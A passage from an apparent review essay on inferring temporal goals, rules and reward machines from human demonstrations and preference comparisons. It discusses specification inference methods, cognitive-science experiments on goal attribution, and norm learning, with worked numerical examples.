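n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

and, before any prior, the probability of the specification is proportional to exp(score).

The score comes from the maximum-entropy principle, under which the demonstrator succeeds with probability p and is otherwise as random as possible. If random behaviour succeeds with probability q, this multiplies the random probability of each successful trajectory by p/q, and that of each failed one by (1 − p)/(1 − q). On its own, this would give a specification and its negation the same score, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

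Suppose the demonstrator in the junction makes two round trips a day for five days, always going to A first and then to B. Random choice would produce AA, AB, BA and BB equally often.

| Specification | Sequences that satisfy it | Chance (q) | exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and later B | AB | 1/4 | 1,024 |
| Both places, in any order | AB, BA | 1/2 | 32 |
| A at some point | AA, AB, BA | 3/4 | 4.2 |
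| Anything | all four | 1 | 1 |

All five demonstrations satisfy every specification in the table, so exp(score) is (1/q)⁵. "A and later B" is 32 times as probable as "both places" and 243 times as probable as "A at some point". Standard IRL couldn't distinguish AB from BA.

The score allows for mistakes, but a small sample can still mislead the observer. If one of the five days is BA, "both places" still fits every day and keeps its score of 32, while "A and later B" drops to 28. With nine days of AB and one of BA, "A and later B" leads again by about 13 to 1.

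### Why the prior has to decide

The specification "exactly this trajectory" also scores 1,024 in the junction, because AB is the only pair of trips that satisfies "A and later B". The score therefore can't distinguish someone who wants that order from someone who wants exactly those moves.

Suppose there are three trips and the demonstrator always chooses ABB. The combined goal, which requires B after A and forbids it earlier, also allows AAB and ABA, so its chance is 3/8, compared with 1/8 for exactly ABB. After five days, "exactly ABB" is 243 times as probable as the combined goal.

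Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove more generally that if several specifications fit the same demonstrations, and each allows everything the previous one allows, the narrowest scores best. The observer therefore needs a prior that favours simple specifications, or a list of candidates that leaves out the overly narrow ones.

If the demonstrator never varies, a fixed prior only delays the problem. Suppose each extra symbol in a formula halves its prior probability. "Exactly ABB" must then be at least eight symbols longer than the combined goal to be less probable after five days, and at least 16 symbols longer after ten. This is only partly a fault, since someone who does exactly the same thing every day may want exactly that. A day of AAB would rule out "exactly ABB", or at least show that the demonstrator sometimes departs from it.

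The theorem also makes the search faster. Calculating q is the slow step, so the algorithm starts from the narrowest specification and moves to broader ones. It calculates q only for a specification that fits more demonstrations than each of its immediate narrower neighbours.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on their robot that must dry off before recharging. The robot already had the rules about reaching a charging tile and avoiding lava, and had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar over four tile colours generated 930 candidates. The algorithm calculated q for 172 of them and returned exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds. Because the result was a yes-or-no condition, they could join it to the old rules with "and", without balancing one reward against another. The test shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often, because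 it covered only one task and the grammar could already express the answer.

### Small and large violations

A yes-or-no score is the same for a carer who once gave an injection too early and a carer who never asks for consent. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) use a graded measure called the violation cost, which is the smallest discounted number of time steps whose deletion would make a trajectory satisfy the formula.

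For example, the sequence C, B, C, A, C, B breaks the rule "no B until A". Deleting the first arrival at B removes the violation. That arrival comes one step after the start, so with γ = 0.9 the violation cost is 0.9. The observer scores a formula by subtracting the expected violation cost of random behaviour from the demonstrator's, so lower scores are better.

Their second criterion is the number of symbols in the formula. They keep each formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length, rather than combining the two criteria into one number. The designer then chooses how much extra length to accept for a better fit.

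The search imitates evolution by starting with 100 formulas, then recombining and altering them for 50 generations. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times in each of two small worlds and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

In the larger world, which has 77 states, a robot has to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, but its battery runs down. All three demonstrations were identical. The robot vacuumed, recharged, vacuumed and recharged again, with one unit of dirt left after ten steps. Every run returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". No run returned the formula that generated the behaviour, because "always eventually clean" was shorter and fitted slightly better.

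Kasenberg and Scheutz say the shorter formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same trajectories. That is reasonable for this room, but a robot that wants a clean room and one that wants to keep vacuuming might behave differently if someone else offered to clean. They acknowledge that an ordinary reward could express the goal in both worlds, and that IRL would probably find that reward faster than their method, one version of which took about nine hours per run in the vacuuming world. The experiments therefore show that the search can run on small problems, but not that it can recover a goal that needs memory.

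### What the demonstrator was trying to do

A demonstrator can fail through bad luck, so the observer has to decide whether to judge the actions or their results. Kasenberg and Scheutz's other world has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1 per cent of the time, and "don't try" never does. The demonstrator always chose "try", but reached the good state only once in three trajectories of ten steps each.

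When the score used only the states, "always good" tied with a formula that nothing can satisfy, and 18 of the 20 runs returned the impossible formula. When it also used the actions, all 20 runs returned "always good".

The chance-based score has a related weakness. Its maximum-entropy model lets the predicted choices depend on what happens later, as if the demonstrator knew in advance when they would slip. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* removes this foresight. It works backwards from the end of each possible trajectory, where success is worth θ and failure is worth 0:

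1. At a point where chance decides, average the values of the possible results.
2. At a point where the demonstrator decides, give each action a probability proportional to exp(its value), and take the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials as the value of that point.
3. Adjust θ until the model succeeds as often as the demonstrator did.
4. Calculate how probable the observed actions and results are under the model.

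This gives every history its own place in a tree that grows exponentially. The paper avoids most of that growth by merging branches that have the same future and skipping choices that make no difference. In its test, a robot takes ten steps, choosing each time from four moves, any of which can slip. The full tree has over a billion paths, but the compressed version for the complete task has 577 nodes.

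The test used six demonstrations of the recharging task, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and didn't dry off in time. The paper compared eight specifications, including the following:

| Specification | Log-likelihood, compared with random behaviour |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

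The full task is about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely as the runner-up, even though one demonstration failed it. "Avoid lava" alone is a worse explanation than random behaviour, although it is part of the task, presumably because a robot with only that aim would have had little reason to go where the demonstrator went.

The clearest comparison uses a single failed attempt to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The causal model makes the intended task more than three times as likely as each alternative, while the earlier model ranks it last, below random behaviour. So an observer can sometimes identify a goal that nobody has achieved. But the eight specifications were chosen by hand, and the paper leaves open how to search for candidates and how to set the prior, which it describes as essential to avoid overfitting.

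### Rules for laying a table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, use a prior that fixes much of the answer in advance by allowing only formulas that combine three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and pairs of subtasks in which the second must not happen until the first has. The observer needs only a record of which propositions were true at each step and a label marking each demonstration as acceptable or not, without the demonstrator's actions or a model of the world.

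The prior generates formulas at random. It can order subtasks as one fixed sequence, several separate sequences or a branching structure. Each clause in a formula doubles the likelihood of an acceptable demonstration that satisfies the formula, while an acceptable demonstration that breaks the formula incurs a large penalty. The algorithm draws 10,000 samples and returns a probability distribution over formulas.

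In the junction, "visit A and visit B" has two clauses, and adding "no B until A" makes three. Five demonstrations of AB therefore favour the ordered version by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, before accounting for the prior. This matches the chance-based result only by coincidence, because the observer here counts clauses and ignores how hard they are to satisfy.

In one simulated test, an agent had to visit five places while avoiding threats. Three places had a fixed order and the other two could come at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was always among the five most probable. When no order was required, the true formula was the most probable one. The search took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty.

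Shah and colleagues then asked six people to lay a dinner table and recorded 71 demonstrations with motion tracking. The rules were to keep clear of the centrepiece, put out every piece the meal required, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior that generates separate sequences, the true formula was always among the top five. With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula added a rule that the fork must come before the spoon. Nobody had set that rule, but all but four demonstrations followed it, so the method can infer a requirement from a habit.

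Something similar happened in simulated air-combat exercises, where an expert had judged 24 missions against three objectives. On missions held out from training, the inferred formulas scored between 0.67 and 0.88 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, while neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The networks were a weak comparison because they only predicted the most common outcome. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which often happened on successful missions but isn't part of the objective.

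### Learning from detours

People usually avoid needless effort, so a detour is evidence that they want something along the way. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use this to learn temporal logic formulas from successful demonstrations alone. They point out that asking a demonstrator to show a robot the wrong behaviour, such as spilling a drink, can be unsafe.

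The observer assumes that each demonstration satisfies the unknown formula and costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the lowest-cost trajectory that does. The algorithm proposes a formula, starting with the shortest, and a planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies it for less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If the planner finds one, the formula can't be right, because the demonstration would exceed the assumed cost limit. The algorithm adds that trajectory to a list of behaviour the true formula must forbid, then proposes another formula. Chou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including a planner that never misses a solution, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations.

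Suppose the test compares routes by their number of moves, and the demonstrator takes C, A, C, B. "Visit B" fails if δ is below 2, because going straight to B takes one move instead of three. "Visit both places" passes, because going to B first and then A also takes three moves. The detour shows that the demonstrator wants to visit A, but not that the order matters.

An observer can detect the order only when following it takes extra moves. If A is three moves from C and B is still one, visiting A and then B takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 moves, while visiting B first takes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. An observer who sees the 7-move route and assumes that demonstrations are at most 20 per cent longer than necessary can reject "visit both places" as the goal, because that goal needs only 5 moves, which is less than 7/1.2 = 5.8. An observer who allows 50 per cent can't reject it, because 5 is more than 7/1.5 = 4.7.

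Chou and colleagues illustrate the same limit with two demonstrations of a task that requires visiting one region before another. One demonstration is also the most efficient way to visit both regions when order doesn't matter, so an observer can't infer the ordering rule from it and needs the other demonstration. They tested their method on a robot arm and a quadrotor and report that it outperformed other methods that learn from successful examples.

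### Inferring a reward machine

A specification can't represent the preferences of someone who values a late success half as much as a prompt one. A reward machine can, but the observer then has to infer its memory states, the transitions between them and the rewards.

This is easier for a learner that receives the rewards itself, like the agent of Xu and colleagues, because it can try a sequence of events and observe the reward. Someone watching another person has only that person's choices as evidence.

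Those choices reveal some of the memory. If the demonstrator goes to A at the start and to B after returning from A, with no deadline, those two histories must correspond to different memory states, unless the demonstrator is indifferent between A and B. An observer can sort histories this way and look for the smallest machine that fits.

However, perfect demonstrations don't reveal the whole automaton. The tolerant automaton for "A and later B" and the strict one that bans an early B differ only after someone reaches B before A, so a demonstrator who never makes that mistake behaves the same under both. Someone who sometimes makes it is more informative, because going to A and then back to B after an early visit is evidence for the tolerant version.

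The rewards are harder to recover than the memory. As with other rewards, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a machine that rewards reaching B can have the same optimal policy as one that instead rewards reaching A and then penalises delay. An observer might infer the second machine and conclude that the demonstrator values A for its own sake.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) uses machines whose transitions carry symbolic reward terms, which can depend on the trajectory so far. The learning agent observes the states and actions but not the machine's memory state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends Bayesian IRL to reward machines. It searches by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and occasionally accepts a worse candidate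 to avoid getting stuck. The paper compares this method in grid worlds with an earlier algorithm that learns only yes-or-no rewards.

More recent work focuses on observers with limited information. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) deals with an incomplete view of the demonstrator's policy, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) deals with trajectories of raw states. Active methods let the learner choose which data to collect, which could help it distinguish reward machines that differ only after a mistake.

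### Comparing whole trajectories

An observer can show someone two trajectories and ask which is better, instead of watching them act. In a common model, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(U₂ − U₁)), where U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of the two trajectories. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. The observer then looks for the utilities that make the person's answers most likely.

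A model learned from comparisons still needs memory. Suppose someone says that visiting A and then B (AB) is better than BA, AA or BB. No rewards for places can produce that ranking. Without discounting, the best fit gives A and B equal rewards and each answer a probability of 50 per cent.

If the model also gives an extra reward of 4 for a visit to B after A, it predicts each of the three answers with 98 per cent probability. A neural network that takes the whole trajectory as input could learn the same distinction without anyone specifying the memory, but its designers would have to find out what it had learned.

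Asking people to compare histories gives more direct evidence than observing their behaviour, because they can rank alternatives they would never choose. If someone always chooses AB, their choices don't show whether they prefer BA to BB, but one question can. However, if the observer's model allows any utility for any history, an answer about AB gives no information about ABA. The observer still has to assume that a few features of the history or a small memory determine the answers.

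### The key and the door

The order of a person's actions is hardest to interpret when the environment forces that order. Suppose a door at B is locked, its key is at A, and someone always goes to A and then opens the door. They may want only to open the door, or they may also want to visit A first. Every possible trajectory that achieves the first goal also achieves the second, so an observer cannot tell the two goals apart, however much behaviour they see in this environment.

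The methods still return an answer, because each breaks the tie in its own way. The table shows the result when the observer knows about the lock and adds the clause "no door until A" to "eventually open the door".

| Method | Effect of the extra clause | Result after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | chance of success stays the same | tie, before any prior |
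| Shah and colleagues | doubles the likelihood of each demonstration | ordered goal favoured 32 to 1, before the prior |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | same violation cost, longer formula | door only |
| Chou and colleagues | still consistent, longer formula | door only |

These differences come from how the methods choose formulas, not from evidence about the person. Shah and colleagues' method favours including the order because it counts satisfying that clause as an achievement, even though nobody could have violated it. Methods that prefer short formulas leave the order out, even if the person would insist on it. Leaving it out is usually the safer guess, since most people who fetch keys want to open doors. But it would be wrong for a carer whose equipment stays locked until the patient signs a form, and who would have asked for the signature anyway.

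An observer with the wrong model of the world can be confidently wrong. Suppose the observer doesn't know the door is locked and thinks any visit to B would open it. The observer would then calculate that two random trips have a 3/4 chance of including B and a 1/4 chance of visiting A and then B. After five demonstrations, the chance-based score favours the ordered goal by 243 to 1, although the person may only have needed the key. The demonstrator's beliefs matter too. Someone who wrongly thinks an open door is locked will fetch the key, and an observer who knows the door is open may mistake the trip to A for a goal.

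To tell the two goals apart, the observer has to see what the person does when the order is optional, for instance when the door is propped open. If the person knows it is open and goes straight through, they wanted only to get through the door. If they still go to A first, they may value the visit or be acting from habit. A long detour makes habit less likely, because people have more reason to drop a habit that takes a lot of effort.

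Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest letting the learner pose new problems with the same propositions and ask the demonstrator to solve them. That would work for keys and doors, but it isn't always acceptable. A hospital, for example, shouldn't suspend its consent rules to find out which carers would still ask. The observer can instead ask for comparisons, such as whether it would matter if a patient had been treated without being asked and agreed afterwards. Answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence than choices with real consequences, but they can cover trajectories that nobody should produce.

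### Where the propositions come from

Most of these methods start with a list of propositions and a rule for deciding when each is true. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave the robot the four tile colours. Shah and colleagues assume that the observer knows all the relevant propositions and which of them are subtasks. Someone must therefore decide which features of the world could matter before the learning begins.

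If the list leaves out the right proposition, the search may return one that happens to accompany it. Suppose a carer refuses to give injections at nine o'clock and gives them at ten, after the patients have agreed. An observer whose list includes the time but not consent can explain every case with the short formula "no injection before ten". An assistant that followed this formula would inject a patient after ten even if the patient had refused.

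Adding more propositions creates the opposite risk, that the observer infers rules the demonstrator isn't following. With ten events there are 90 possible rules of the form "X before Y". If the demonstrator does all ten in a random order each time, each rule has a 1 in 32 chance of holding in all five demonstrations, so the observer should expect to find about three false rules. Twenty demonstrations would almost eliminate these coincidences, but the observer could still mistake a habit, such as putting the fork out before the spoon, for part of the goal.

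Chou and colleagues relax the assumption by learning both where a proposition is true and how the formula uses it. In their example of a robot that fills a cup, grasps it and delivers it, the observer could infer from the demonstrations which positions count as "delivered". The observer still has to know how many propositions there are and what general shape their regions can take. This works for propositions about position, but consent can't be defined as a region of space, because two patients can be in the same position and say the same word when only one has understood the question.

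## Do people have goals of this kind, and do they see them in others?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rewards over states leave out familiar human motivations, such as the desire to keep a promise and the value of narrative coherence (roughly, the wish for one's life to make sense as a story). A Markov reward can't easily express either unless a designer carefully builds the relevant history into the state.

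### Promises and life stories

Suppose Ann gives Ben £50 on Friday. If she promised it on Monday, she is keeping her word, and if she didn't, she is giving him a present. If the state records only how much money each of them has, the transition is the same in both cases, so any Markov reward function gives it the same reward.

The formula G(promise → F keep) also omits the possibility that Ben releases Ann from her promise. Changing "keep" to "keep or release" fixes this. The memory state then has to record whether a promise is outstanding, but not when Ann made it.

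A reward doesn't always need memory of the past to capture a preference about how a life unfolds. Suppose someone rates the four quarters of one life 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of another 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both lives total 20, and with discounting the declining life has the higher return. But if the state includes the person's age, a Markov reward can give later years enough extra weight that the improving life has the higher return.

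Coherence is harder to express with rewards over states. Suppose someone would be happy to spend both halves of her career in medicine, or both in music, but thinks that switching would make her life less coherent. If the state doesn't record her earlier career, the second-half reward for medicine has to be higher than the reward for music to keep a doctor in medicine, and lower to keep a musician in music. This is the same conflict as in the tablet example. In practice, her skills would usually show which career she had before.

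These examples make it plausible that people have temporal goals, but they don't show how common such goals are.

### Plans and preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention that people's intentions can be represented as partial plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this idea in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

Suppose someone decides in March to visit her sister on the first weekend of June. Her plan is partial, because she hasn't chosen between the train and the coach, but it already affects her later choices. She has to work out how to get there, and she rules out other plans for that weekend. She also won't reconsider the visit unless something important changes.

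For Bratman, this is how intentions differ from desires. A desire to see her sister is one consideration among many, while an intention settles the question. People need to settle questions in advance because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with other people and with their own future actions.

A temporal goal has some of these features. The formula F(A ∧ F B) leaves the route open, as a partial plan does, and an agent pursuing it acts differently at C once it has been to A. But the formula doesn't represent commitment. Suppose a woman at the junction wants to visit A and B and doesn't mind which comes first. She decides to visit A first, and when she gets back to C she goes to B, as she would if she cared about the order. But if she had found the path to A closed, she would have gone to B first and to A later. Someone who didn't want to visit B until after A would have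 waited.

The reverse is also possible. Someone can want A before B without having decided to go to either.

A modeller could add a memory state that records which plan a person has chosen, and reward her for following it. But if following the plan earns a reward of 2, she will turn down a new option that is better by 1, even when switching would do her no harm. On Bratman's account, a good enough reason can justify dropping a plan, and someone who drops it for that reason hasn't failed, whereas a trajectory that breaks a formula counts as a failure whatever the reason.

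Promises fall somewhere in between. Like a plan, a promise commits a person to doing something, but that person usually can't cancel it alone.

### Goals that people invent

When people invent a game, they say what counts as success, so nobody has to infer it from their behaviour. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, recruited people online to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each person to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They kept 98 games after removing duplicates and any that were unclear, too complex or against the instructions.

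The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program that specifies what the player has to do and how many points it earns. The programming language includes operators for time, such as "once", "then" and "until". They also built an interpreter, modelled on reward machines, that scores a recording of someone playing by tracking the player's progress through each part of the game.

One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. When the block lands, its position doesn't show where the player threw it from, and the player's position doesn't show whether they stepped off the rug and back on. So the score depends on the history unless the state records these facts.

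Davidson and colleagues also repeat the example of Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. The order doesn't matter, but the state has to record which spaces he has already used.

The programs share many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures, ignoring which objects they referred to. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once. The three most common combine into a rule for throwing a ball into a bin.

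These figures show how people build games out of common parts, but not how often they care about order. As with the key and the locked door, the steps of a throw have to happen in order whether or not the player wants them to. A player has to hold a ball before throwing it, and the ball has to leave their hand before it lands. A program that lists these steps in order may therefore only be describing a throw.

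Davidson and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new games. It learned to score games by comparing human-made games with randomly altered versions of them, then searched for varied games with high scores. The researchers asked 100 other people to rate human-made and generated games without telling them which were which. They collected 892 sets of ratings on seven questions, such as how fun, creative and human-like each game was.

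Some generated games had the same broad features as a human game, such as the same mix of throwing and stacking. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those of the human games on any question. Other generated games combined features in new ways. Raters found these less human-like and less fun to watch than both other groups, and harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games.

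The raters often disagreed, which makes small differences hard to detect. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the matched games are as good as the human ones. The ratings also can't show whether people represent goals in their minds as programs.

The games themselves are better evidence about people's goals. They show that ordinary people readily invent goals whose success depends on a sequence of events, and state them clearly enough for a computer to check. But Davidson and colleagues asked only for games that could be scored, and left out those that needed too much interpretation. They acknowledge that a goal like "I want to do well in school" would be hard to write as a program.

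### How people interpret a detour

People also have to work out each other's goals from behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They compared four models of how an observer might interpret behaviour like hers:

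- *Fixed goal*: she is heading for one place, and any detour is random.
- *Changing goal*: after each move, there is some chance that she switches to a different goal.
- *Subgoal*: she may want to pass through another place on the way to her final goal.
- *Latest move*: she is probably heading for whatever she last moved towards.

All four models assume that people usually take efficient routes but sometimes make mistakes. The observer infers the goal from the route, as in IRL.

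Baker and colleagues showed people animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes. In the first experiment, participants watched part of a route and rated how likely each of three marked places was to be the goal. In the second, they saw a longer route and rated how likely each place was to have been the alien's goal at an earlier point. In the third, they watched up to four complete routes by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

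| Model | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | Future route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment is the most relevant to temporal goals. The two routes were a direct one and one that passed through a possible subgoal. People expected the indirect route if the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same point, especially from different starting places. They didn't expect it if a wall explained the bend in the earlier routes, or if the earlier routes had no point in common.

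The changing-goal model did badly here because it treated each detour as a change of mind, and so predicted more changes at random. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. Only the subgoal model could use several past detours to predict that the alien would make another.

No single model matched people's answers best in all three experiments, so people seem to adapt their idea of a goal to what they see. In each experiment, the best-matching model also gave the movements on the screen the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself.

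An agent with a subgoal may need memory, like the agent in the junction, so people do attribute goals that a Markov reward over places may be unable to express. But the subgoal model always puts the subgoal before the final goal, and none of the models covers an agent that wants to visit both places in either order. The experiment therefore shows that people infer a deliberate visit from a detour, but not that they think the order matters to the agent. The samples were also small, and Baker and colleagues note that people may be unusually good at interpreting movement through space.

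### "A and B" or "A then B"

In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) tested the order directly. Their model builds desires out of places using "and", "or" and "then". It distinguishes a desire from an intention, which is one sequence of steps that would satisfy the desire. A desire for coffee and milk allows two intentions because someone can buy them in either order, while a desire to exercise and then bathe allows only one.

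This is close to the difference between a preference and a plan. A person who buys coffee before milk intends to buy them in that order, although the desire behind the plan is only to have both.

The model assumes that people choose between intentions with Boltzmann rationality, where utility is the reward minus the cost of the route. The observer then compares how probable the observed route is under each desire, using a prior that favours desires with short descriptions.

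Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 19 pictures to 33 people in the United States. Each picture showed an agent's route to one or more of three places, over one or two days. For each picture, participants rated three possible desires from 0 to 10. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92. A simpler version, which only checked whether a desire fitted the route and then favoured the shortest description, correlated at 0.80.

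In one picture, the agent visits place A and then place B, which are equally near its starting point. Participants thought it more likely that the agent wanted "A then B" than "A and B" in either order. The full model can explain this, because an agent that wanted both places in either order would have been just as likely to start with B. The simpler version can't, because both desires fit the route and have equally short descriptions. When participants saw the same route on two days, they became more confident that the order mattered.

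The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the alternative route. The table compares the two desires when β is 1 and each move carries a penalty of 1.

| The order A, B is | Chance of it if either order is fine | Odds for "A then B" after one day | After five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| as short as B, A | 50% | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| two moves shorter | 88% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| two moves longer | 12% | 8.4 to 1 | about 42,000 to 1 |

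When the routes for both orders are equally short, the odds are the same as those given by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' chance-based score for "A and later B" against "both places". When A comes first only because that route is shorter, the order provides very little evidence about what the person wants.

The result is good evidence that people can see a preference for order in someone's behaviour. But participants only rated the three desires that the model ranked most probable, so the experiment can't show how often people would think of "A then B" on their own. The difference between the two correlations was also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.18.

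The observers may also have been wrong about what the person wanted. If someone who doesn't care about order plans to visit A first and then does so every day out of habit, each repetition would increase both the model's and the participants' confidence in a preference the person doesn't have.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose someone at the junction always goes to A and then to B. A temporal goal is one possible reason, and the table lists seven others, each with a change that would help to rule it out. Someone who wants to avoid B until they have visited A, and who knows about the change, would still go to A first in every case.

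| Other explanation | What the observer changes or checks | What the person does if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| They often change their mind | watches on many more days | varies the order |
| They are hungry, and A has food | feeds them before they leave | goes straight to B |
| They need information from A | tells them beforehand | goes straight to B |
| They are acting from habit | swaps the positions of A and B | turns the usual way and reaches B first |
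| They go to whatever is nearest | moves B closer than A | goes to B first |
| They planned to start with A but don't mind | closes A until noon | goes to B first |
| They are following someone else's rule | suspends the rule | may go in any order |

Hunger is the hardest of these to separate from memory, because both are hidden from the observer and both can change when the person visits A. Suppose a mouse leaves its nest, drinks at one end of a maze and then explores the other end. A model whose rewards depend on whether the mouse has already drunk will predict its behaviour better than one that attaches a fixed reward to each place, but the mouse may have moved on because it was no longer thirsty. If the state included its thirst, a Markov reward could explain everything it did.

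The difference is in what else can change the hidden state. Water from a dropper would end the mouse's thirst without a visit to the first end of the maze, but only a visit can make it true that the mouse has been there. So even if adding history improves the fit, that doesn't show whether the mouse has a temporal goal.

Knowledge raises a similar problem. Someone may visit a friend before going to the shop because they don't know what the friend needs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models observers who jointly infer what someone believes, wants and can see. This is better than assuming that the person knows everything and explaining all their behaviour by their desires.

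Habits and limited planning can also hide a temporal goal. A carer who firmly believes in asking first may forget to do so in an emergency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend treating apparent mistakes as the result of using limited time and mental effort sensibly, as when people rely on habit instead of planning. On this approach, an observer should give more weight to decisions someone has thought about for longer, so the carer's calm decisions would count for more than the rushed one.

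That would help when a habit or a slip conflicts with what someone wants, but much less when the two match. A carer who always asks, out of both habit and conviction, behaves the same way as one who asks only out of habit, until something interrupts the routine.

No test in the table is conclusive alone. Someone may vary the order by mistake, or go straight to B because they misunderstood what had changed. Several tests together are more convincing, especially when the person gives a reason that fits the results.

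### Norms that depend on the past

The last explanation in the table, that the person is following someone else's rule, is common enough to need its own models. A customer who pays before leaving a shop may care about paying, or may only want to avoid trouble. Either way, someone new to the shop needs to learn the rule.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little propose a method for learning such rules by watching people who follow them. If everyone takes the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If it sees different actions in the same state, it treats all of them as permitted, and it treats any action it has never seen as forbidden.

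On its own, this step would lose the order in the junction. The demonstrator goes from C to A one time and from C to B another, so the learner would conclude that both moves are always allowed.

The learner also looks for facts that change in the same order in every demonstration. In a simulated supermarket, shoppers take different routes, but all pick up a basket and later pay. The learner infers that it must have a basket at some point and must have paid at some later point. This goal has the form "A and later B", and the learner can infer it because the state records both having a basket and having paid.

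Scheutz and Little report that an agent using their method learned a shopping task faster and broke no norms. They acknowledge that some of the learned obligations may only be efficient actions. For example, if every shopper passes the milk on the way to the till, the learner may be unable to tell a convenient route from a rule.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a yes-or-no test of an agent's history. An obligation has a trigger, a result the agent must bring about, and a deadline. In the paper's simulated world, agents collect apples beside a river. When the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, agents with the role of cleaner have to clean it within 20 steps. Checking whether they meet this obligation takes about 20 memory states, because the modeller has to count the steps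 since it was triggered.

The learner assumes that the other agents share a set of norms and also pursue their own interests. It treats an action that goes against an agent's interests as evidence of a norm, and combines evidence from all the agents. This helps separate norms from personal goals, since several agents with different interests are unlikely to act against those interests in the same way by chance.

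In one experiment, a learner watched three agents that followed five norms, and had to identify those norms among 68 possibilities. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83 per cent of the five on average. But only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were correct, which means it accepted roughly 13 norms to find four. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, such as cleaning the river at a slightly different level of pollution. Others were accidental. For example, the learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because regular cleaning meant that it never saw them do so.

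The learner also had trouble with an obligation that agents often failed to meet. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and didn't always catch them. After 300 steps, the learner still gave this norm a probability of only about 0.4. As with the robot that slipped before it could dry off, an observer who looks only at results may miss what someone is trying to do.

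Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced the agents one at a time with newcomers that had to learn the norms from the others. A ban on taking too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600.

One reason is that each obligation applied to a particular role, so newcomers had few agents to learn it from. Another possible reason is that every ten steps, the agents randomly redrew the norms they would follow, with likelier norms more likely to be selected. Suppose an obligation takes 30 steps to carry out and has a 50 per cent chance of being in each draw. The agent will stick with it through all three draws only one time in eight. The rest of the time it goes back to collecting apples, and the others see nobody fulfil the obligation. These agents could represent an obligation that extends over time, but they had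 nothing like Bratman's intentions to keep them working on it until it was done.
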